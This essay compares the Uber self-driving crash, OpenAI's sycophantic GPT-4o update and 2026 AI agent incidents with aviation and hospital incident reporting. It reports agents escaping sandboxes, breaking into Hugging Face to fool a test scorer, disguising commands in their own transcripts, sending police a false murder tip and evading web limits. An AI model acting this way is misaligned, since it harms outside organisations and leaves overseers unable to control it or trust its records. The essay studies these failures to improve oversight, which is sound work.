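Staff at Uber and OpenAI noticed signs of trouble before three well-documented failures: a fatal car crash in 2018, a harmful chatbot update in 2025, and a break-in at another company by OpenAI's agents in 2026. It is fairly clear who saw which signs and what they decided, but much less clear why they made those decisions.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

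On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing her bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo running Uber's driving software, with an operator behind the wheel to take over if the software failed. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last few seconds before the crash.

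| Seconds before impact | What the software concluded | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | There is a vehicle ahead | Kept going at about 44 mph |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The object is "other", then a vehicle, then alternately one and the other | Kept going |
| 2.6 | The object is a bicycle | Kept going |
| 1.5 | An unknown object is partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer around it |
| 1.2 | A bicycle is fully in the lane and a collision is imminent | Held back from braking for one second |
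| 0.2 | Braking can't prevent the collision | Sounded an alert and began to slow gently |

The operator grabbed the steering wheel about 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg at 39 mph.

The sensors had detected Herzberg in plenty of time, but each time the software reclassified her, it discarded her earlier positions. It therefore treated a woman walking steadily across the road as a series of new objects and couldn't predict her path. It also made no allowance for people crossing outside a crosswalk. According to WNYC's *Feds Say Self-Driving Uber SUV Did Not Recognize Jaywalking Pedestrian* (2019), it never recognised her as a pedestrian.

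Uber's engineers had deliberately added the one-second delay, which they called action suppression, to stop the car from braking hard for hazards that weren't real. During that second, the software could check its conclusion or the operator could take over. If hard braking could no longer prevent a collision after the delay, the software didn't brake hard even to soften the impact. At 43 mph, a car covers about 19 metres in a second. If the car had braked at 7 metres per second squared as soon as the software recognised the danger, it would have hit Herzberg at under 20 mph, if at all.

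The Volvo also had its own collision warning and automatic emergency braking, which Uber switched off whenever its software was driving, partly because its radar and Volvo's could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the crash with its own system on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and was going slower than 10 mph in the other three.

Some of these decisions were defensible at the time. A car that brakes suddenly for no reason may be hit from behind. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* reports 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's test cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, most of them minor rear-end collisions. These may well have made false braking look like the bigger danger. In a more worrying incident, the operator had to take control to avoid a head-on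 collision.

But holding back the brakes made the car depend on an alert operator, and Uber had weakened that defence too. Until October 2017, each test car carried two people. Uber then cut this to one, who had to watch the road and log events on a screen. A lone operator watching a car that usually drives itself does much the same job as Mackworth's volunteers. Cameras in the cars recorded the operators, but managers rarely looked at the footage. On the night of the crash, the operator spent about a third of the trip looking down, and her phone was streaming a television show.

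At least one person at Uber had raised concerns. Robbie Miller, a manager in the testing operation, emailed executives on 13 March 2018, five days before the crash, and the news site The Information published the email that December. He warned that the cars were routinely in accidents and that one had been damaged nearly every other day in February. He recommended bringing back the second operator and running far fewer cars, but evidently couldn't order these changes himself. The executives who could had only five days to act, but a company can ground a test fleet in an afternoon, as Uber did after Herzberg's death.

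#### What the NTSB concluded about culture

The NTSB found that the probable cause of the crash was the operator's failure to watch the road because she was distracted by her phone. It also blamed Uber for inadequate risk assessment, poor supervision of its operators and too little action against automation complacency, all of which it attributed to an inadequate safety culture. The NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the behaviour of the car and the operator "symptoms of a deeper problem", according to IndustryWeek's *Uber Self-Driving Car Unit's Safety Culture Slammed by NTSB* (2019).

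Blaming bad decisions on a bad culture is circular if investigators inferred the culture from those same decisions. In Uber's case, there was separate evidence. The self-driving unit had no safety manager, no operational safety division and no formal safety plan. An inspector could have discovered these gaps before anyone died. The decision to cut the second operator is also telling, because anyone assessing the risk would have had to ask what the remaining operator was now expected to catch alone.

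Uber stopped testing on public roads after the crash and resumed in Pittsburgh that December, with two people in each car, Volvo's emergency braking switched on and the one-second delay removed. None of the changes to the cars required new technology, so Uber could have made them before the crash. In August 2020, it promised to publish more safety information (Laing, 2020, *Uber Expands Self-Driving Safety Report After NTSB Slams Culture*). It agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020.

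### The flattering GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update made the model sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI later wrote that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively, which could be dangerous for people with mental health problems. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week.

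OpenAI had run automated evaluations on the update, given it to a small share of users to see whether they preferred it (an A/B test), and asked expert testers to talk to it. In its later account of the failure, OpenAI wrote that the evaluations generally looked good and that the users seemed to like the model, but that some of the expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Staff had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the evaluations OpenAI used to decide on releases measured it.

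OpenAI then had to decide whether the testers' impressions were reason enough to hold back an update with good results. It released the update and later called this the wrong decision. It didn't say who made the decision, but the testers had no veto.

The good results were weaker evidence than they looked. OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that these had probably weakened the part of the training that kept sycophancy in check. It then ran an A/B test to check whether another group of users liked the update. People tend to like being flattered, so the test was likely to reward the fault that the training had introduced. In Reason's Swiss cheese model, the training and the test were two slices with the same hole. The expert testers were the most independent check OpenAI had, because they judged the model's behaviour and not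 just whether they enjoyed it.

Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, thought the biggest mistake was following the metrics instead of the testers (Willison (2025)). ISPR's *Perils of presence* makes a similar criticism. The newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic, pointing out that odd models are common in AI development and that it can be very hard to tell exactly what is wrong with one.

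A made-up example shows why this is hard. Suppose 5 of every 100 updates have a serious fault, and testers feel uneasy about 4 of those 5 but also about 19 of the 95 sound ones. Only 4 of their 23 warnings, or about 17%, would be right. A company that cancelled every update that made its testers uneasy would cancel nearly five sound ones for each faulty one.

But instead of either releasing or cancelling the update, OpenAI could have delayed it for a week, asked the testers what bothered them and written an evaluation to test for it. The New York Times reported in November 2025 that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had found this version too eager to validate users, which is a much more specific warning than "slightly off". If the report is right, OpenAI had enough information to know what to test.

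Users complained within days of the release. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day. It also promised to add evaluations for sycophancy and to treat problems with a model's behaviour as a reason to block a launch, even when the evidence is a tester's judgement and the A/B tests look good. This sensible response gave testers' impressions a formal place in launch decisions. But the promise only covered launches, and most of the damage in OpenAI's next major failure came from a model the company never meant to release.

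### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit weaknesses in software. It ran the test, called ExploitGym, in a sandbox, an environment meant to be isolated from the internet. It had switched off some of the usual safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. AI agents got out of the sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, apparently to look for the answers to the test. Most of the activity came from an internal research model, but GPT-5.6 Sol, a version of which OpenAI sells, also took part.

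OpenAI's staff had seen signs of this behaviour for weeks. Agents that were supposed to work separately had been leaving each other messages on an internal server, which OpenAI had set up only to supply them with software. The table follows the timeline in OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date (2026) | What staff saw | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An internal team saw an agent using the message board, and saw agents reaching the internet without permission. | OpenAI describes no response. |
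| 27 June | After a security alert, responders traced suspicious network activity to an ExploitGym run and found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a way into the network. | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. |
| 5 July | The server had gone down late the night before. Responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. | They took it offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
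| 6 July | Responders had identified the flaw that gave agents this control. | They brought a rebuilt server online with that route blocked, and reported the flaw to the software's maker. |
| 7 July | OpenAI describes no new findings. | The cybersecurity evaluations resumed. |

Agents reached the public internet again on 8 July and set up a new message board the same day. Between 11 and 13 July, they compromised parts of Hugging Face's live systems and copied private data and code.

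OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own tests for another week. Hugging Face announced on 16 July that it had been attacked, and the next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. On 19 July, another alert led OpenAI's responders to an ExploitGym run, and they began stopping the runs about five and a half hours later. On 20 July, they found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored and realised that the two companies were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI made this public the following day.

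#### Who could have stopped the tests

The on-call staff on 27 June had the best early chance to act, because they already knew that the agents were communicating and moving through the network in ways nobody had intended. Their advice is understandable, even if it looks wrong now. A test of hacking skills is supposed to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so tracing an alert to ExploitGym may have seemed to explain it. This is a guess, since OpenAI gives no reason for the advice.

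They also couldn't have foreseen Hugging Face in particular, but they didn't need to in order to justify a pause. If pausing a run does a hundredth as much harm as an escape, pausing is worthwhile whenever the chance of an escape is above 1%. OpenAI has never published an estimate of either harm, but losing a few days of testing would presumably do much less harm than what followed.

The decision to resume on 7 July is harder to defend. OpenAI knew by then that agents had taken control of an internal server and caused an outage. Responders had blocked the route that the agents used, but had not changed the agents' tendency to look for one. OpenAI also had reason to find out what else the agents had tried.

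According to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for detecting and responding to incidents were not aware of the message board or of how much the agents' communication mattered on 5 and 6 July. Responders had known about the board for eight days, and another team had seen it about 40 days earlier. In what Westrum calls a generative organisation, the bad news would have reached those leaders. At OpenAI, the alarms alerted someone on 27 June, two weeks before the agents broke into Hugging Face, but what that person learned did not reach them.

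The design of the test also contained an early warning sign. The ExploitGym paper had said that some of the tasks might be impossible, and OpenAI later found that 198 of the 898 had never been solved by any model. These made up 22% of the tasks but 93% of those that agents discussed on the message board. OpenAI had given persistent agents many problems that they probably couldn't solve honestly, which is a good example of a latent condition.

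### What OpenAI changed and what it left unexamined

OpenAI's plan has four parts: stronger isolation, more monitoring, better training of the models and a clearer process for responding to incidents. Its rules about who must act, and when, most directly address the decisions made in June and July.

OpenAI has extended its automated monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and evaluations. It had previously concentrated on employees' use of AI for coding. The most serious alerts now page staff at any hour, who can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. The company is also building a way to end evaluations automatically if nobody responds, and a tool for stopping every run of a particular test at once.

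The 30-minute rule is probably the most important change. On 27 June, the run continued because staff saw no need to stop it. Under the new rule, it would stop unless they could show that nothing was wrong. NASA's managers should have accepted the same burden of proof before the two shuttle accidents.

The rule could also cause alarm fatigue if most alerts are false, especially since staff will be under pressure to clear them quickly so colleagues' experiments can continue. OpenAI could check for this by reviewing a sample of the alerts that staff dismissed, but it doesn't mention doing so.

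OpenAI also plans to specify which behaviour must be escalated, which teams must take part, and who decides whether to pause or restart work. It describes this last step as clarifying "decision rights", which suggests that they were unclear before, though OpenAI doesn't say so directly.

The report is much less informative about the decisions. OpenAI doesn't explain what the team that saw the message board in May did with the information, or why the on-call staff in June thought the run could continue. It doesn't name the person or group that approved the restart on 7 July, or say what they were told. It also doesn't discuss workload, deadlines or whether pausing would have delayed anything, all of which air accident investigators would normally ask about.

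OpenAI calls the document a technical report and says it is still reviewing how it responds to such incidents. It acknowledges that, with hindsight, some early signals could have prompted an earlier response. A company may reasonably publish its technical findings first, since other developers can use them to protect themselves. OpenAI says the outside review by METR and Redwood Research covered the models' behaviour, so that review wouldn't fill this gap either.

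Without that review, it is hard to tell whether the plan addresses the right problem. OpenAI claims that its current monitoring would have paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That may be true, but the security team had already received an alert two weeks before the breach. Another alert would have helped only if people had responded to it differently.

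#### The escape in September

The new arrangements soon failed in practice. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that an internal research model got out of a restricted training environment on 20 September 2026. Forkast's *OpenAI Paused RL Training After a Model Found the Internet* (2026) reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown failed and the model ran for another two and a half hours. That is five times the 30 minutes OpenAI's plan allows for deciding whether to pause.

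OpenAI paused training afterwards, for the second time since July. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*, reports that the security upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. Detection had clearly improved, since a team noticed the breach in minutes rather than weeks. The ability to stop the model had not improved enough. A company can discover that a shutdown doesn't work by testing it before an emergency.

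### David Robinson's resignation

On 3 October 2026, The Atlantic published an essay by David Robinson, who had just left OpenAI after three and a half years. Japan Today's *AI needs safety layers like nuclear plants* reports that he had overseen the safety reports for 12 major launches and led the drafting of the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI's policy for managing severe risks from its models. He called the company's culture "broken".

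Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's term for releasing a system, looking for problems and improving its safeguards. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026) quotes him as writing that this trial and error "guarantees periodic failures", which grow as the systems become more capable. He cited the Hugging Face break-in as an example. He thought such mistakes were typical of OpenAI's fast, flexible way of working. He wanted AI companies to adopt the layered safeguards and slow planning of nuclear power and aviation, so that one person's error couldn't cause a disaster.

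In *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards* (Constantin, 2026), the departing staffer called his former colleagues smart and hard-working people who try to make good choices, but said the company was not taking enough care as it "sprints from one launch to the next". His description resembles Vaughan's account of NASA's managers before the Challenger launch.

The argument works better for failures that can be reversed. Trial and error dealt with the GPT-4o update fairly well because OpenAI could withdraw it within days, although it may already have harmed some users. It works badly for errors that can't be undone, such as the Tempe crash or the exposure of Hugging Face's secrets, which OpenAI couldn't retrieve from wherever the agents had posted them. Robinson's conclusion therefore depends on how many future failures will be reversible, and he expects fewer of them to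 be as models improve. Aviation and nuclear power also learned a great deal from accidents, so even if AI companies copy their methods, some of the lessons they need won't exist yet.

OpenAI replied that it was tightening the security of its research and testing systems, working more with outside testers, improving its live monitoring, and making sure its models didn't become more capable than it could safely manage. These safeguards don't address Robinson's claim that the pace of launches leaves too little time for care. OpenAI gave a better answer that week when, Constantin reports, it shelved the launch of its Astra model after the model failed the company's own safety tests. A company with a healthy safety culture would do the same. But this was one launch, shelved two weeks after an embarrassing escape, and it doesn't show how OpenAI acts under less scrutiny.

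#### How much a resignation proves

Robinson was well placed to see how OpenAI weighed safety before a launch. It is less clear how he would know what happened in the on-call rota on 27 June, and the published accounts of his essay report no new facts about it. People who resign in protest are also the most unhappy, and colleagues who disagree with them have less reason to write essays.

Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's team for controlling future AI systems, had made the same complaint when he resigned in May 2024. He wrote that safety culture and processes had "taken a backseat to shiny products", as Fortune (2024) reported. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and the team's other leader, had left days earlier. Leike couldn't have been influenced by hindsight about events in 2026, and he and Robinson had different jobs. Two senior people describing the same problem more than two years apart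 is decent evidence that the pressure to launch is real, but it doesn't establish that this pressure caused the decisions of June and July.

Other recent departures are harder to interpret. Bot Mutiny also mentions reports that OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The dismissals have no known connection to Robinson's resignation. They would be strong evidence about safety culture if the researchers had been trying to raise a concern, but weak evidence if the allegation is true.

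### Was it an ordinary security failure?

Ordinary errors can also explain the Hugging Face incident, without reference to culture. OpenAI relied on another company's software, which contained flaws nobody knew about. It gave many agents the same credentials for the server, and it monitored research systems less closely than its products. Its responders then fixed the weakness they had found and assumed that the intruder was gone, which is a common mistake. Companies outside AI make all of these errors, and the usual remedy is better engineers and stricter controls.

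Rosenquist (2026) argues in *OpenAI Pauses Training Again Due to Escaped AI* that AI companies are technically brilliant but lack experience and leadership in cybersecurity, which is a different discipline. OpenAI gives a partly similar explanation, writing that agents' behaviour doesn't always fit the traditional categories of a safety or security incident. A security responder usually wants to know whether an outsider has broken in, and on 27 June none had. The same message board might have alarmed a safety researcher, but apparently none was on call.

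This reading fits much of the evidence. It explains the June decision without assuming that anyone valued speed over safety, and it avoids the circular reasoning of blaming a bad culture for every bad outcome. It also fits the timing of OpenAI's response. Staff took the server offline on 5 July, the day they discovered the compromise, which suggests that they cared about the danger.

It explains the restart less well. The rebuilt server was online about five and a half hours after responders opened the incident, and the tests resumed the next day. By the standards of ordinary security work, that is very quick for a system that an intruder had controlled for more than a week. Before reconnecting it, investigators would usually want to know everything the intruder had done, and a search of the server's records would have turned up the message board. Whether somebody preferred a quick restart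 or didn't realise there was a choice depends on what the organisation had taught its staff to expect.

The two explanations imply different remedies. If this was a security failure, OpenAI needs stronger sandboxes and more experienced responders, and the first half of its plan should be enough. If it was a cultural failure, new controls will also weaken when they get in the way of a launch. The September escape doesn't show which explanation is right, because a capable model may find a gap in even a careful company's controls.

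OpenAI's unpublished review of its own process could do more to settle the question. If the on-call staff had written criteria for stopping a run and applied them correctly, the criteria were wrong, and OpenAI can rewrite them. If somebody asked for a longer pause before 7 July and a manager refused, the restart would look much more like the decision to launch Challenger.

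## How do organisations learn from incidents and near misses?

Only OpenAI can learn from a review that it keeps to itself, although other developers run similar tests and could make the same mistakes. Airlines had this problem in autumn 1974, when a United Airlines crew approaching Dulles airport, near Washington, misunderstood what air traffic control had cleared them to do, descended too early and narrowly missed a mountain. United warned its own pilots. About six weeks later, on 1 December, a TWA crew made the same mistake on the same approach and flew into the mountain, killing all 92 people on board.

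### Why pilots report their own mistakes

In 1975, the FAA invited pilots and air traffic controllers to report near misses, but many didn't trust an agency that could suspend their licences. The FAA therefore asked NASA, which understands aviation but can't punish pilots, to receive the reports instead. NASA has run the Aviation Safety Reporting System since 1976 and received more than two million reports.

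Suppose a pilot misreads an instruction and climbs 1,000 feet too high. She writes to NASA explaining what happened and why, and an analyst may phone her for details. NASA then stamps the part of the form with her name on it and returns it to her. NASA removes any other identifying details and may add her account to a database that anyone can search. If analysts notice an urgent hazard, such as a misleading chart, they alert the FAA or whoever else can fix it.

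The stamped slip proves that she reported. The FAA's rules bar it from using the report itself to punish her. If it learns of the mistake another way, such as from radar, it can still record a violation. But it won't fine her or suspend her licence if she reported within ten days, the mistake was unintentional, and it hasn't found her in violation in the previous five years. This protection doesn't cover crimes, accidents or lack of competence.

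Confidentiality alone would give a pilot little reason to report a mistake to NASA, since she could keep it more private by saying nothing. The penalty waiver gives her a reason, because the FAA may already know about the mistake. The limits on the waiver keep the scheme close to a just culture.

Pilots' reports can't show how often a mistake happens, because pilots choose whether to file them. A rise in reports about altitude errors could mean that pilots are making more of these errors, or only that more pilots expect the FAA to catch their mistakes.

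### What hospitals miss

Hospitals also ask staff to report mistakes, but with much less success. In a 2012 study, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services compared the harm that doctors found in Medicare patients' records with the harm that hospital staff had reported. Staff had reported about 14% of the harm the doctors found. They hadn't considered another 61% reportable, and hadn't reported the remaining 25% for other reasons. A 2025 follow-up found that hospitals were still missing about half of patient harm.

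Fear of punishment is therefore only part of the explanation. A pilot knows when she has left her assigned altitude, but a nurse may regard a bad reaction to a drug as an ordinary complication. Hospital staff also usually report incidents to their employer, and often never learn whether anything changed. The on-call staff who saw OpenAI's agents using a message board on 27 June may also have found it hard to recognise an incident, because activity that looks like hacking is expected during a hacking test.

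A hospital that receives more reports may be safer than one that receives fewer. In the 1990s, Edmondson studied medication errors in hospital units and expected the better teams to make fewer, but their recorded error rates were higher. A researcher who didn't know the rates then visited the units and found that staff talked about mistakes more openly where the rates were high. Edmondson concluded that the better teams were probably reporting more errors, not making more.

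Suppose one ward makes 200 errors a year and reports 14% of them, while another makes 100 and reports 60%. The first files 28 reports and the second 60, so the safer ward looks more than twice as dangerous. A manager who rewards low report counts will therefore reward underreporting.

But a ward's reports may also rise because it has become more dangerous. One way to tell is to check a random sample of records, as the inspector general did. An AI company could do this fairly easily because its agents leave logs. Reviewers could read a random sample of the logs and count how many of the problems they found had already reached the people responsible for safety.

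### Why accident investigators don't regulate

Since 1975, the NTSB has been independent of the Department of Transportation, which includes the FAA. Investigators need this independence because the regulator may have helped cause the accident. The NTSB found that one contributing factor in the TWA crash was the FAA's failure to clear up confusing terminology it had known about for years. An office inside the FAA would have had more difficulty writing that. Many of the assumptions the NTSB criticised after the 737 MAX crashes were likewise consistent with the FAA's own guidance.

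The separation also makes it easier for witnesses to talk. The NTSB can demand documents and testimony, but it can't fine anyone. Federal law also bars people who sue for damages from using its accident reports as evidence, though they can still use the underlying facts. But the NTSB can't change rules either, so the FAA may reject its recommendations.

The NTSB has only a few hundred staff and relies on manufacturers and airlines for technical help. These companies' engineers help gather the facts but don't write the analysis, and the NTSB can remove a company that breaks its rules. In 2018, it removed Tesla from the investigation of a fatal crash after the company published information about the crash during the inquiry.

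### American guidance on AI incidents

AI developers have no equivalent of NASA's reporting system or the NTSB. In October 2026, however, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), National Security Agency (NSA) and Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) published guidance for them. *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* contains ten practices, mainly for companies that train or test highly capable agents with little human supervision. The agencies call these systems "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for advanced AI.

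The agencies define a control incident as one in which agents take significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise the operator's limits on the task or its means of human oversight. An unauthorised payment by an agent may qualify even if the agent hacks nothing and harms nobody outside the company. If an outsider tricks the agent into misbehaving, the agencies treat its actions as instructed and class the event as an ordinary cybersecurity matter. A near miss is an event that stopped short of a control incident but created a foreseeable or imminent risk of one.

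An airline would call it a near miss if something went badly wrong but nobody was hurt. The AI guidance sets a lower bar and counts even a harmless escape from a sandbox as an incident. By this definition, OpenAI probably had a control incident by late May 2026, when its agents were reaching the internet without permission. However, the word "significant" is open to interpretation, and the agencies have deferred a common severity scale.

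Companies should write down their own criteria for incidents and near misses, then run drills that cover detecting an incident, responding, recovering and reporting. A drill could include an automatic shutdown like the one that failed at OpenAI in September. The agencies also want companies to have a channel for outsiders to report problems, which would help a victim like Hugging Face that doesn't know whose agents are attacking it.

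Hoefer (2026) explains in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* that after an incident, companies should preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and write a report. They should also keep logs that are hard to tamper with, and strengthen their controls before they restart the agents. This last practice addresses a mistake OpenAI made when it restarted its tests two days after discovering that agents had taken over a server.

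Root causes may be harder to find in a model than in an aircraft, but a company can apparently learn something useful from an incident it can't fully explain. Anthropic investigated cases in which its Claude models had broken into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests, and could not identify a single root cause. It did learn that its audits before release had given no warning of such severe misbehaviour, and it has since added a test with a badly configured hacking exercise that has no legitimate solution, much like the impossible tasks that OpenAI's agents had faced.

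All ten practices are voluntary, including the one on notifying the government. A week before the agencies published them, the White House's new Super Intelligence Force had called notification "not optional". Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, note that the task force did not explain what would happen to a company that failed to report. One of the task force's co-chairs also heads the Federal Trade Commission, which can take companies to court. In aviation, NASA receives pilots' reports so that pilots don't have to confess to an agency that can take action against them. NIST would be closer to NASA's role, because it writes standards and does not punish companies.

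### Legal thresholds for reporting

California's SB 53 already requires developers to report some incidents, but state officials held that the break-in at Hugging Face fell below its threshold, probably because of how the law defines a reportable incident. The law covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over a billion dollars of damage. It also covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model, but only if somebody dies or suffers bodily injury, and nobody was hurt at Hugging Face.

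Another part of the law comes closer to covering the incident. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, unless the deception occurs in a test designed to elicit it. OpenAI's test measured hacking, not deception, so the exception might not apply. But the reporting rule also requires the deception to show a materially higher risk of catastrophe, which is easy to dispute after an incident with limited damage.

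California's governor vetoed a broader bill, SB 1047, before signing this one. Scott Wiener, who wrote both, says it was a mistake that the narrower law didn't cover the break-in (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). In August, OpenAI itself asked California to strengthen the law (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*). New York and Illinois have also enacted frontier AI laws that include incident reporting (AEI, 2026, *Regulating the Frontier*).

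The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to track serious incidents and report them to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay. OpenAI notified European authorities about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* points out that the EU doesn't require independent investigations or require developers to routinely share lessons with one another. Under similar rules in 1974, United could have reported its near miss to the authorities without TWA's pilots hearing about it.

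GovAI, a think tank, makes seven recommendations:

- Extend mandatory reporting to near misses.
- Cover incidents during training, testing and internal use.
- Require independent investigations of sufficiently serious cases.
- Require more reliable ways to trace an agent to whoever is running it.
- Specify which data developers must preserve.
- Try out safe harbours, which would give companies some legal protection for early and candid reports.
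- Make developers plan how to fix failures, check that they do it, and share the lessons across the industry.

The first two would probably have made the most difference in 2026, because the early signs at OpenAI were harmless events inside the company. But a company that runs tens of thousands of agents at once could produce more near-miss reports than any agency can read, and officials who receive many trivial ones will start to skim them. NASA deals with this by having analysts screen every report and pick out the urgent ones.

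### Six days inside OpenAI

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes the most thorough outside look at an AI incident so far. Two staff members of METR, which evaluates AI models, and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, worked at OpenAI's offices for six days. They concluded that about 1,200 agents had used the message board and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face.

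According to the investigators, the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how their test's automated scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Many agents already had a way to produce the answers, but wrongly believed that the scorer would check how they had obtained them. Early accounts had said that the agents wanted to steal the answers. The correction matters for prevention, because hiding the answers better wouldn't have removed the motive.

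The agents had also learned to falsify their own records. In about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated, agents had disguised some commands as others, though only on a small scale. The agents could have misled an investigator who relied on those transcripts alone, which is a good argument for tamper-resistant logs.

OpenAI controlled much of the inquiry. It set the period the inquiry covered, 26 June to 13 July, and could redact any non-public information except the general terms of the work. It also gave feedback on the report's emphasis and tone. The investigators wrote that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted it. They took no fee, but Wijk and colleagues estimate that they used about $400,000 in free credits for OpenAI's models.

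The period under review included the decisions to continue the tests on 27 June and to resume them on 7 July, but the scope excluded those decisions. It also excluded OpenAI's own investigation, its planned fixes, and earlier incidents in training. An air accident investigator would be similarly limited if they could study the autopilot but not the airline's management.

Within those limits, OpenAI shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited the investigators back twice when they pointed out gaps in their data. But NTSB investigators don't need a company's invitation to investigate. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* lists what METR had asked for in July, including the ability to interview staff, rerun the models and search the training data. METR expected a full investigation to take weeks or months.

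### The false police tip

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent Philadelphia police a tip about an unsolved murder. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene, although the website gave no description. Anthropic had told the model to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It had forbidden the model to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out filling in forms.

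An Anthropic AI model sent police a false tip about an unsolved murder in Philadelphia. The police system marked the tip as spam, and no detective saw it. Anthropic found it on 28 September and told the police on 7 October, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

Anthropic took 72 days to discover the tip and another nine to report it. A law requiring companies to report an incident within three days of discovering it would have cut this 81-day delay by only six days. Such a deadline can also reward a company for not looking, since the three days start only when somebody notices the incident. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, had warned in July that AI companies may lack the monitoring to catch their own incidents. Outsiders sometimes notice first. *Early rogue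 AI agent activity and attempts to hack found on urlquery.net* (Cable, Chiu and colleagues, 2026) used public records to trace agent activity back to at least March.

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) covers the tip and cases where Claude exploited a flaw to run commands on a server, worked around restrictions to reach data that required a fee, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on its web access. Anthropic judged that the known cases had minimal impact. It withheld the names of the organisations involved, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems.

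That is a sensible reason, but it limits what readers can check. The public learned from a State Department official, not from Anthropic's report, that a model had submitted 20 visa applications on the department's website. Hoefer explains that the model was supposed to use a practice form, but the form failed to load, so the model found the real one. The department didn't process any of the applications.

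Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that Anthropic then switched off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. This change goes further than a new instruction about forms.

Members of Congress have also asked Anthropic about its earlier cybersecurity incidents. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Casar, they asked for a second time whether anyone had noticed unusual network traffic before 23 July, and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing the logs. They wrote that the company's first reply hadn't addressed the question. Like OpenAI's report, Anthropic's disclosures give much more detail about what the models did than about what people noticed and decided.

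### Two accounts of the same test

In October 2026, Trajectory Labs, a company that evaluates AI models, gave agents an impossible task and told them never to give up. The agents searched for benchmark answers on the website of Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Epoch AI's *AI agents attempted exploits on our website* records three events in which agents probed the site and impersonated its staff. The agents didn't get any private data.

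Both organisations published accounts on the same day. Neely (2026), in *Incident reports as the practical AI regulator*, recounts that Trajectory tried to redirect the agents to a local copy of the website, but they recognised it as a copy and twice returned to the real one. Trajectory also disclosed a gap in its oversight while a manager was on medical leave. The larger companies' reports lack this kind of detail about people. Any company with one manager in charge of a dangerous test can prevent such a gap by naming a deputy.

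Epoch proposed three minimum standards for evaluators: get informed consent before testing on someone's systems, monitor the test actively, and report fully afterwards. Neely argues that knowing the other side would publish did more than any law to keep both sides' accounts honest. That seems plausible, but this depends on a victim who notices the incident, knows who is responsible and is willing to speak, and a near miss inside a company has no such victim.

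### Candour and legal exposure

The more useful an incident report is, the more legal risk it can create for the company that writes it. Hoefer points out that an account of what failed, and of what engineers knew at the time, would help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as it would help another developer. ABC News reports that an AI safety group has already sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in. A cautious lawyer would presumably advise a company to describe its models' behaviour in detail but say little about its managers' decisions.

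That is roughly what AI companies have published, though possibly for other reasons. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, which it released in September 2026 with six reports of unexpected behaviour, is also about models. If legal risk is why these reports leave out human decisions, some protection for candid reports would help other developers learn about the decisions that matter most.

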